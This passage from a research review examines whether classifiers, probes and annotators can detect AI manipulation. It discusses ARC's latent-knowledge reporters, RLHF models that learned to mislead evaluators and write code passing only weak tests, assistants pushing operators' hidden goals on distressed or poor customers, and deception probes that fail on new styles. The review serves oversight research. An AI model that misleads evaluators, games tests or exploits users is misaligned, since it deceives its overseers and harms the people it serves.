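The accounts differ on the slow shift mainly over intention. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to mislead, and there was none. The narrow definition by Susser and colleagues requires someone to target a weakness, while their broad one can arguably cover a slant that nobody intended. Klenk's account could count the shift as manipulation or not, because the developers were careless but had no wish for users to support the station.

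The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same issue with an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases purchases. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention, and another is that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Two intermediate responses are to call the influence "manipulation-like" or to attribute the manipulation to a careless designer.

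Which of these responses is best depends on what the label is for, so the choice looks much like Hart's problem with the park. A court deciding whether to punish a company has good reason to ask what its staff intended. A developer who wants to protect users has less reason to ask, since the effect on users is the same whatever the staff intended. The court and the developer could extend the concept differently without either being mistaken, which is the situation Armstrong describes.

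Noggle, Klenk, and Susser and colleagues differ about whether the slow shift is manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues draw on all three accounts, but their definition covers only deliberate influence, so they have in effect chosen between them. Under their definition, a classifier would be correct not to label the slow shift manipulation, because it isn't deliberate.

The accounts also disagree about some familiar tactics. Nagging counts as manipulation on the account that requires only pressure, but usually not on the account that requires hidden influence. Philosophers treat this as a problem for the hidden-influence account, because people already agree that nagging can be manipulative. There may be no such agreement about a flood of true facts, in which case it can't be used to test the accounts in the same way.

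Researchers could survey people, explaining how each new technique works and asking whether it is manipulation. Broad agreement among people who hadn't discussed it would suggest that the ordinary concept already covers the case. If they remained divided after learning all the relevant facts, someone would have to decide how to classify the technique. The surveys would also need to measure agreement about familiar tactics as a baseline, since the students who labelled film dialogues for Wang and colleagues agreed only moderately.

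### Whether the endorsement test is circular

Tarsney's definition of manipulation doesn't use the idea of manipulation, so it isn't circular as written. The difficulty arises when researchers try to create semi-ideal conditions. There is far more public information about nuclear power than anyone could read, so they have to select some of it. If they select unfairly, they can produce the endorsement they want, just as the assistant did. So they seem to need a way to recognise misleading selection before they can test for it.

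The order and wording of the information matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. A researcher who gives both figures still has to put one first.

Varying the conditions can partly break the circle. Supporters and opponents of the station could each choose half of the material, and different participants could see it in different orders. If everyone still endorses about the same level of support, the details of the presentation hardly matter. But suppose the endorsed level varies between 40 and 60 depending on the presentation. The user whose support rose from 30 to 70 moved closer to an endorsed level of 60, from 30 points away to 10, but further from one of 40, from 10 points away to 30. The test would give no single answer for this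 user, although an assistant that pushed support up to 95 would clearly fail it.

The result also depends on how much of the conversation researchers test, because a "statement" in Tarsney's sense can have any length. If the endorsed level is 60 and each exchange moves the user up 0.2 points, the first 150 exchanges bring the user closer to that level and the last 50 take them further away. The whole series passes, but the last 50 exchanges fail when tested alone.

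Secret techniques create another gap because semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information. Details such as the timing of an app's rewards may appear only in a company's records. People in those conditions would know the facts about the two options but not that anyone had steered their choice. If they did know, some might reject a choice they would otherwise endorse. Researchers could include the company's records, but if nobody understands the technique, even complete records might not explain what happened.

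The influence can also change what people later endorse. Suppose an assistant spends months teaching a user to distrust engineers and regulators. When researchers show the user all the available evidence, the user dismisses most of what the engineers wrote and endorses the belief the assistant encouraged. The assistant passes the test because the test doesn't require good deliberation. The definition doesn't specify whether the endorsement should come from the user as they were before the influence or as they are after it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with Bob.

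Researchers could avoid this by choosing other people at random from the same population, before any of them had used the assistant, and placing them in semi-ideal conditions. Their judgments would show what users would probably have endorsed without the assistant. This gives only a group average, so it can't be used to tell whether the assistant manipulated a particular person. Like the similar baseline that Carroll and colleagues examine, it also penalizes changes that people are later glad of.

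Even for groups, the comparison needs people whom the assistant hasn't influenced. Such people become harder to find as more people use the same few assistants and as AI systems write more of the public information that the test relies on. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would also take thousands of hours of human work at a minimum, which he considers unrealistic at scale.

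## When annotators cannot see the influence they judge

Even if a new technique has a correct classification, annotators may label it incorrectly. They see only a few friendly questions in the airline assistant's sequence, so they will probably label it acceptable. A classifier trained without any such sequences could accept or reject them, but one trained on these labels would learn to accept them.

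A model may still contain the information that annotators lack. If it accurately forecasts which questions will sell vouchers, it probably represents something about why those questions work. Developers would like to extract that information in a form people can understand. Researchers have studied a general version of this problem, usually with diamonds as the example.

### Counting diamonds in an unfamiliar model

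Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. A model's ontology is the set of basic things it is built from. Diamond is easy to define in a human ontology, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But to choose its actions, the AI has to count the diamonds in its own forecasts, and its model of the world might be any program that correctly predicts what its webcam will show, which need not have any part labeled "carbon".

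The programmers do know what one part of the model means, the predicted webcam image. But if they reward the AI for images of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

They could instead force the AI to use models made of atoms, in which every carbon atom is an object of type 6, and have it count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. This works until the AI's experiments show that atoms have parts. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons. The AI can't do this, because it can only consider models with indivisible atoms. Its best explanation is then that it lives in a simulation of nuclear physics, run on a giant computer made of indivisible atoms, so it tries to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. Arbital reports that nobody has proposed a formula for making the chemist's adjustment automatically.

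Even a successful adjustment involves choices. Once the AI can count neutrons, there is still the question of whether the heavier carbon-14 also makes diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which knowing more about chimpanzee brains doesn't settle.

Manipulation is harder to locate in a model than diamond is. A model trained on millions of airline chats might represent a customer as several thousand numbers that help predict the next reply. None of these numbers has to correspond to reasoning, pressure or regret. Any rule for identifying manipulation from them would also determine how borderline cases are classified, just as a rule for identifying diamond would determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

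### The vault and its reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask how developers could train a system to translate between the two ontologies. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. It works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
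2. People judge forecast videos as good or bad, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast video gets the best judgment.

The search may pick a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show an old picture. People approve it because the video looks fine. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, which is the "latent knowledge" in the paper's title, since it could hardly have forecast the video otherwise.

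To access it, the developers attach a reporter that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are certain of the answer, including obvious thefts, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about harder scenes.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond and reports the diamond's location. For example, if the model records what is at every position in space, the translator searches those positions for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the forecast video to work out what a person watching it would believe, and reports that.

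| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

If training includes only scenes like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score, because many rules can fit the same set of correct labels. Adding even a few hidden thefts gives the human simulator the higher score, since people mislabelled those scenes and the simulator copies their mistakes.

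A few mistaken labels can be enough to make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose each reporter gives its answers with 99.9% confidence. A mistaken label then has a probability of 0.999 under the simulator and 0.001 under the translator, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by 999. Even if training initially favoured the translator by a billion to one, four such labels would reverse this. Correct labels wouldn't help, because both reporters predict them equally well. Only predictable mistakes have this effect, since both reporters give the same low probability to a random error such as a misclick.

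Christiano and colleagues think developers can probably keep such mistakes rare enough in the vault case by penalising only answers that people are sure are wrong, and by rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly. In an appendix, they suggest that an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They worry more about how to favour the translator when all the labels are correct.

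"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas by having one side propose a training method and the other look for a case that defeats it. One idea is for trusted people to operate the vault in its example, try to fool other people, and label the results themselves. Similarly, a skilled con artist could write conversations and mark the manipulation that ordinary annotators would miss. These labels would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary annotator, but not one that simulates the best possible human reasoner. The latter would still fail when a technique relies on something that no human understands.

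Another idea is to favour simple reporters, since a translator needs only a dictionary between two models, while a simulator needs a whole model of human thinking. But if the predictor's ontology is strange enough, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human thinking. Christiano put the chance that some method works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Asking whether a customer is being manipulated

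The same argument applies to the airline. Suppose its predictor takes a conversation and a draft reply and forecasts what the customer will do. The developers attach a reporter to answer "Is this customer being manipulated?" and train it on annotators' labels. A direct translator would base its answer on how the customer's choice comes about in the predictor's model. A human simulator would predict what an annotator would say after reading the transcript. Both would classify an invented deadline as manipulation and a plain explanation of the fare rules as acceptable. The simulator would also classify the question sequence as acceptable, because the annotators would.

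The human simulator is probably easier to learn here than in the vault, because the airline's predictor already models how people react to text, and an annotator is another person reacting to text. The vault's predictor mostly has to model doors, thieves and cameras. Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that reuse a predictor's model of people, but set this possibility aside because they think a reporter could learn to model people anyway.

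The airline's case is harder than the vault in two ways. First, its question may have no plain factual answer. The report covers only "narrow" questions, whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. An appendix illustrates this limit with a man whose brain contains tiny machines that control his speech. If they make him say that Paris is the capital of France, a reporter that attributes his answer to his schooling is plainly wrong. But if someone asks him for a random number and the machines make him say "seven", the reporter may call it chance, because people had no better explanation in mind.

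Whether a customer is being manipulated may not be as narrow a question as whether the diamond is in the room, since philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. If the concept can reasonably be extended to new cases in two ways, there are two direct translators, and labels for familiar cases may fit both. Developers could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether the customer would have taken the refund if the assistant had explained both offers and said nothing more. A wrong answer would be a factual error, but someone would still have to decide which answers amount to manipulation.

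Charlie Steiner, a commenter on ARC's announcement of the report, doubted that even the vault avoids this difficulty. He argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world, and that a search for good-looking outcomes may find the cases where this matters. Replying to a different commenter, a co-author wrote that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that clear cases are easy to construct. For manipulation, the clear cases are mostly the familiar ones, which annotators can already label without a reporter.

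The other difference is that successful influence can change the person who labels it, so the more persuasive the assistant is, the more likely the label is to be wrong. A thief who tampers with the vault's camera doesn't affect the owner's judgment, but an annotator reads the same text that influences the customer. After reading dozens of true claims in favour of the power station, the annotator may come to support it, and then see the assistant's case as a fair summary of the facts.

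Some techniques persuade the annotator as well as the target, but others don't. An offer timed for when a customer is tired won't work on a rested annotator, who can't see that the timing matters. The label is wrong in both cases, but an annotator who only lacked information might correct it after learning about the timing, while one persuaded by the argument may not.

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to take a majority vote among several annotators. Suppose each annotator independently accepts a manipulative message with probability e.

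| e | One annotator gives the correct label | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 2% |

For a technique that fools most annotators, adding more annotators makes the final label less accurate. Their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either. Two annotators give the same label 52% of the time when e is 0.4 and 68% of the time when it is 0.8, so a dataset could look more reliable for the stronger technique. The errors are also predictable from the message, which favours a human simulator. The suggestion to penalise only answers that people are sure are wrong doesn't help here, because annotators may be sure that the message is acceptable.

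Christiano and colleagues explicitly leave subtle manipulation outside their main problem. A narrow reporter can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The paper's example is a ten-second advert chosen so carefully that a viewer decides five years later to spend their time making paperclips. The viewer can look back over how they reached this decision and find nothing wrong.

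Their tentative remedy can be applied without anyone recognising the manipulation. Before seeing any advert, the viewer would have been indifferent between many possible ones, almost all of which would have left them thinking the paperclips a bad idea. The remedy gives more weight to what the viewer would conclude on average across all these adverts than to what they conclude after the one they actually see. For the airline, developers could simulate a customer's choice after each of 1,000 equally friendly openings. If the customer chose the refund after 990 of them, choosing the voucher would reflect the assistant's choice of opening more than the customer's own preferences.

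The average can also be misleading. If only 10 of 1,000 explanations made the fare rules clear, this method would discount the choices of customers who had understood them. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, so the average would favour madness over the effects of ordinary air. They would handle such cases by presuming in favour of the conditions people are used to. They also acknowledge that asking an AI how people would have turned out in other circumstances may require more than solving their main problem.

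### Answers trained to win approval

The report is theoretical, so it contains no data on how often labels are wrong in practice. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common method of training a language model against a reward model, which is itself trained to predict people's judgments.

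In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of such arguments and the other to people's general preferences between chatbot replies. In a second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests.

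People then evaluated 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct evaluations.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All evaluations that were wrong, before and after |
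|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they weren't careless. After training, the arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests more often. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

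In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results, which otherwise look like a clear case of influence that causes its own labelling errors. During training on the passages, the program cut each story so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to raise the score. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

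Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories may not explain everything. They reran only this setting, one of three, and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues told them that they had left information out deliberately, because hurried human evaluators can't check a long text either.

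The evaluators did make mistakes, so the study is still good evidence that a model can write wrong answers that people accept more often. It is weak evidence that normal training with adequate information produces such a model. A reward model for manipulation may be closer to the original experiment than to the corrected one, because a transcript doesn't contain the facts the label depends on, such as what the customer would otherwise have chosen. Chandna and colleagues could restore the missing stories, but for an unknown technique, perhaps nobody recorded the missing facts.

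### Whether translation comes naturally

Even without special precautions, reporters may learn to translate. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. A human simulator has to work that out again from the video, reasoning as a person would.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. When judging additions for Bob, for example, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. Using 12 datasets and eight base models, they produced 96 models that could answer correctly but in some contexts didn't.

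The researchers then fitted probes to the models' internal activity, using only prompts with Alice's name. Two rules fitted this training data equally well. A probe could track the correct answer, like a direct translator, or it could track the model's upcoming output, which stands in for the human simulator in this experiment. The two rules give different results on Bob's prompts.

Probes in the middle layers of the networks mostly tracked the correct answer. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues calculated

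share of gap recovered = (A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

where A is the probe's AUROC on Bob's prompts, A₀ the AUROC of a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes, and A₁ that of a probe fitted to Alice's correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It still recovered 75% when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes attached to later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Which rule a probe learned therefore depended partly on where the researchers attached it.

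More recent experiments also favour the hopeful view. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by the same lead researchers and others, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often led it to reveal the fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona to a model and trains that persona to report what the model knows.

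In the experiments with names and secrets, the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could check the answer. Mallen and colleagues also had correct labels for all of Alice's prompts. A manipulation probe would have to learn from familiar tactics, which annotators usually judge correctly, and then detect techniques that fool them. That is a bigger step than going from easy sums to hard ones, because the labels could be wrong and the concept itself might be unclear.

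However, Wen and colleagues found that a kind of probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code with an AUROC of 99.3% did little better than guessing on their own trained models. The probe may have failed because these small models didn't represent which of their outputs were wrong, especially if training had withheld part of the task from them. The same could happen with the airline's assistant if its training taught it only that a certain order of questions earns a reward, because the network would then contain no explanation for a probe to extract.

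Mallen and colleagues point out that such a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose annotators miss 80% of the cases of some technique and a probe independently misses 40%. Together they miss 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, though combining them also adds false alarms. If training has produced a human simulator, the probe misses the same cases as the annotators, and together they still miss close to 80%.

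## How detectors and pretrained models do on tactics left out of training

Researchers can estimate how well a detector will handle a new technique by leaving a labeled tactic out of its training data and then testing the detector on it. Few studies of manipulation have done this, and the closest to a real test comes from customer service.

### Four vulnerabilities and their tactics

Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 domains, such as health, insurance and travel, each with two options. They asked each of 15 language models up to 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept a decision only if at least 80% of that model's clear answers agreed. They then made the option the model had recommended less often the goal of the operator, the company that deploys the assistant and writes its instructions. If the model then pushed that option, the instructions were probably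 the reason.

Each customer's message mentioned one of four vulnerabilities: distress, tight money, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to talk to. A matching control message stated the opposite, for example that money was no issue. The instructions came in five versions:

- no goal
- a plainly stated goal
- a goal that the assistant had to hide while writing like a neutral adviser
- a goal described as company policy, approved by management and the legal team
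- a goal worth 100 points whenever the customer complied

A reply was exploitative if at least one sentence used the customer's situation as a reason to take the operator's option, decide immediately or stop asking others. To measure whether models aimed at vulnerable people in particular, the researchers calculated

τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where V₁ and V₀ are the shares of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers with and without a goal, and C₁ and C₀ are the same shares for the control messages. With a plainly stated goal, the nine open-source models pushed the operator's option in 54.1% of replies, up from 13.9% with no goal. The value of τ was 10.4 percentage points for tight money and 6.7 for distress. It was about zero for customers with nobody to talk to and slightly negative for those who knew little. Overall, 14 of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress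 or money worries to do so.

Detectors then had three tasks: finding exploitative pushes among all replies, separating them from ordinary sales talk, and working out whether an operator's goal had caused a push, since models sometimes push an option without being told to. The researchers trained the detectors only on data from open-source models with a plainly stated goal, because an outside auditor could generate such data.

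The first task was the easiest, and the best detectors reached AUROCs of 94–97% on it. But in a more natural mix of replies, where 9.1% were exploitative pushes, one of these detectors found 67% of the pushes, and about a third of its flags were false. Changes in the test data affected results on the other two tasks very differently.

| Replies used for testing | Exploitation or ordinary sales talk (AUROC) | Operator's goal or not (AUROC) |
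|---|---|---|
| Same models, plainly stated goal | 88.6% | 94.9% |
| Unseen closed-source models, plainly stated goal | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Same models, writing like a neutral adviser | 89.4% | 61.2% |
| Unseen closed-source models, writing like a neutral adviser | 90.1% | 53.3% |
| Same models, writing like a caring friend | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Same models, giving only plain facts | 90.6% | 48.0% |

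Detectors of exploitation generalized well to new models and new styles of writing, but less well to new vulnerabilities. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three of the four vulnerabilities and tested them on the fourth, the AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. Leaving out a family of models lowered the AUROC by only 1.4 points compared with a similar control, and leaving out one of the 12 domains lowered it by 0.2.

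A likely reason is that each vulnerability drew a different main tactic. The assistants mostly told distressed customers that the operator's option would bring relief. For customers short of money, they usually described the cost as a saving or an investment. They flattered customers who knew little, or appealed to experts and to what other people do. When customers had nobody to talk to, the assistants most often offered to be the one they could rely on. A detector trained without this last group therefore has to recognise a tactic that was rare or absent in its training data.

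The 11-point drop may overstate the effect of a new tactic, because the customer's message was unfamiliar too. When only the wording of the customer's situation was new, the AUROC fell by 6.2 points. But the test may also understate the effect. The offer to be someone the customer can rely on made up less than half of the exploitative sentences in its category, so the training data probably included some of the other tactics. And every held-out reply fitted the same definition of exploitation, which mentions a weakness the customer has disclosed. The airline's friendly questions need no such disclosure, so they are further from the training data than anything in this experiment.

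The detectors learned more than stock phrases. Banning the most predictive ones, such as "given your" and "you mentioned", from reworded replies lowered the AUROC by only 3.2 points. In another test, the researchers swapped the customer's situation for its opposite, so that the same reply exploited one customer and not the other. A detector trained on such pairs classified 96.1% of these replies correctly when given both the message and the reply, and 50% when given only the reply. Most of the swapped conversations sounded unnatural, but accuracy was still 93.7% on the ones that sounded natural.

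### Recognising a hidden goal

When the assistant wrote like a neutral adviser, judging whether an operator's goal had caused a push was close to guessing. On 50 such replies, a detector was right 58% of the time, and the two human annotators were right 56% and 66%.

When the researchers trained detectors on a mix of all four kinds of goal instruction, the AUROC for neutral advice from the closed-source models rose from 53.3% to 84.3%. That mix included neutral advice, so the result shows that a detector can learn this style from examples, not that it can recognise the style without them. When they left neutral advice out, the AUROC on the open-source models stayed at 59.5%. The remaining instructions varied in how the company justified its goal or rewarded success, but none told the assistant to hide anything.

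Detectors trained on a different mix of plainly stated goals, caring friends and plain facts did much better, reaching 81.7% on neutral advice, which they had never seen. This is some of the best evidence that a detector can extend to a new style. It fits Ord's point about dimensions that never vary in the examples, because adding two other ways of hiding a goal made the examples vary in the relevant dimension. These detectors still scored 13.6 points lower than a detector trained on neutral advice itself.

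That last detector scored about 95% on a task that people could hardly do. The researchers knew which instructions each assistant had received, so they didn't have to rely on annotators noticing anything. But the detector may have learned how these models write when told to hide a goal. It scored 94.2% and 92.8% on the two other hiding styles, but only 57.9% on goals that nobody had told the assistant to hide. An assistant that acquired its goal through training, with no instruction to hide it, might not write the same way.

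### New scams of a familiar kind

A detector for scam websites seems to handle new attacks far better. In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that uses a screenshot of each page and the text visible in it to detect pages that push people into unsafe actions, such as calling a fake support line or downloading harmful software. They collected 7,012 screenshots from 74 scam campaigns. For each of ten randomly chosen campaigns, they trained a detector on data that excluded that campaign, then tested it on the campaign's pages.

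The AUROC was at least 99.6% for all ten campaigns. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless pages triggered a false alarm, the detectors caught 99.3% of the scam pages overall. A detector trained on this data caught 97.8% of the pages collected several months later from ten more campaigns, at the same false-alarm rate.

These results are impressive, but a new campaign is much less novel than a new tactic. A campaign is a set of similar pages that scammers spread across many websites. The collection covered six categories, such as fake downloads, fake virus warnings and fake lotteries. Each category had at least three campaigns, so leaving one campaign out of training always left others of the same kind in. A fake download page for a different program still needs a download button and a reason to press it. In the airline example, the equivalent would be testing on a second airline that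 uses the same invented deadlines in different words.

The detector's mistakes suggest that it relied on such resemblances. It flagged a harmless cosmetics site because its "Spin to Win" pop-up looked like a fake lottery, and it missed some scam pages with unusual layouts. King and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on pages that differ sharply from its training data. A harder test would leave every fake lottery out of training, for example, and check whether a detector trained on fake virus warnings and downloads still caught them.

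### Deception probes and uneven results by tactic

Other recent work helps explain when a detector extends beyond its training examples, and much of it uses probes that detect deception from a model's internal activity. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts, which failed after trivial changes. When examples in four styles were added, the probes also worked on styles absent from their training. This resembles the result for hidden goals, since variety in style trained the probes to ignore style, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a new kind of deception.

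The evidence on different types of deception is less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes in search of one that would work across different deceptive situations. The best single probe improved the AUROC by only 3.2 points over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 10.8 points, but this is a best case because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. In synthetic data, probes matched to a type in advance often beat the baseline. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception could have different internal representations, though some overlapped heavily. If the representations of manipulation also vary by type, a detector trained on some types is unlikely to catch the others reliably.

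Performance also varies widely between tactics that a model already has a definition for. Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025), in *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*, gave GPT-4o-mini a definition and examples of each of 40 tactics and tested it on 100 real scam emails. The model found flattery in 37 of the 40 emails that contained it and threats in 12 of 29, but guilt in only 1 of 10. The true gap might be larger, because the expert who set the correct answers started from the model's own labels. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and newer ones may do better, but comparisons of several models also show uneven results. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), most models did well on loaded language and name-calling, while results for other techniques differed widely.

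Detectors and pretrained models also have trouble with tactics spread over several steps. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested an AI agent that looked for manipulative design on websites. The agent found extra form fields and highlighted buttons more reliably than tricks that required comparing pages or noticing what was missing. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 11,573 real scam conversations and found that models picked up some warning signs but struggled to follow how the manipulation developed from turn to turn. Smith and colleagues needed access to their assistant's plan to warn users about its tactics, because the classifier they built to work without the plan agreed with it very little, scoring below 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance.

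None of these studies tested on a tactic left out of training. They are still relevant because a detector that misses familiar tactics when they are subtle or slow is unlikely to catch new ones that are both.

### Recognised cues and actual influence

A detector could perform perfectly on recognised cues and still predict influence poorly. Akbulut and colleagues measured both cues and influence in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read a set of one-sided cards. The researchers recorded changes in participants' opinions and whether they then took an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

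On public policy, the model was about as influential when told to use manipulative cues as when told not to deceive. In the other domains, telling it to use cues made it better at strengthening opinions that people already held about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. It was not significantly better at reversing opinions about investments or at getting people to put money into them.

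In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged outsiders or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have tried guilt more often with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known how many the two versions used when discussing money and health.

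The cues may still be the right ones for some purposes, even without a consistent link. A failed guilt trip is still manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, so a developer who wants an assistant that never guilt-trips anyone can reasonably count guilt trips.

The finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use cues to detect influence more generally. A low count doesn't rule out a substantial effect on people, which could come from a technique that nobody has listed. Tactics that mostly annoy people can also produce a high count. The link between cues and effects may change with the setting, so a detector tuned in one setting could be wrong in another. People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

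### What pretraining may add to the labels

The results so far are mostly about detectors fitted to labelled examples. The hopeful view is that a large language model already has a much richer concept of manipulation from pretraining, so the examples only have to indicate which concept is meant.

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2023 piece *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that developers could get its judgment by asking. The same reasoning applies to manipulation. A current model can explain why a friend's guilt trip is unfair and discuss cases that are in no labelled dataset.

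But a judge that only matches most people is not good enough when most people miss the influence. A model that has learned human judgment from human text could easily approve the airline's questions, as annotators would.

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect more than an imitation of human judgment. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in 2021. He starts from the idea that most details of a system don't matter far away from it. If X is the full state of a system and Y is something distant from it, there is often a short summary f(X) such that

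P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

For example, X might be the position and speed of every molecule in a box of gas. For most things outside the box, only a few quantities matter, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's hypothesis is that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. This is stronger than the claim that learners prefer simple rules, because it implies that the world itself makes some concepts useful to anyone who wants to predict it.

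For manipulation, X could be everything that happened in a customer's mind during a conversation, and Y what they do over the following months, such as complaining, regretting the voucher or warning friends. Suppose that knowing whether the assistant bypassed the customer's reasoning provides most of the information X contains about Y. Any system that predicts people well would then benefit from representing this fact, including when the technique is new. But different techniques may have different later effects. A customer may drop a belief based on a lie after discovering the lie, but keep a preference created by well-timed rewards even after a full explanation. A good predictor would then need several concepts, and none of them might match what people call manipulation.

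The disagreement among philosophers and the scattered representations of deception both suggest that manipulation may not be one natural abstraction. Neither is strong evidence, because people can disagree about borderline cases of a concept and still agree on the clear ones, and deception is only one form of manipulation. Training on human writing also favours learning what people call manipulation, because that concept helps a model predict text even where it isn't the most useful summary of the world.

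Experiments from 2025 show more directly that narrow training can affect a broad concept. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would harm its user. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found patterns in a model's internal activity that helped control this behaviour, including one associated with a toxic persona.

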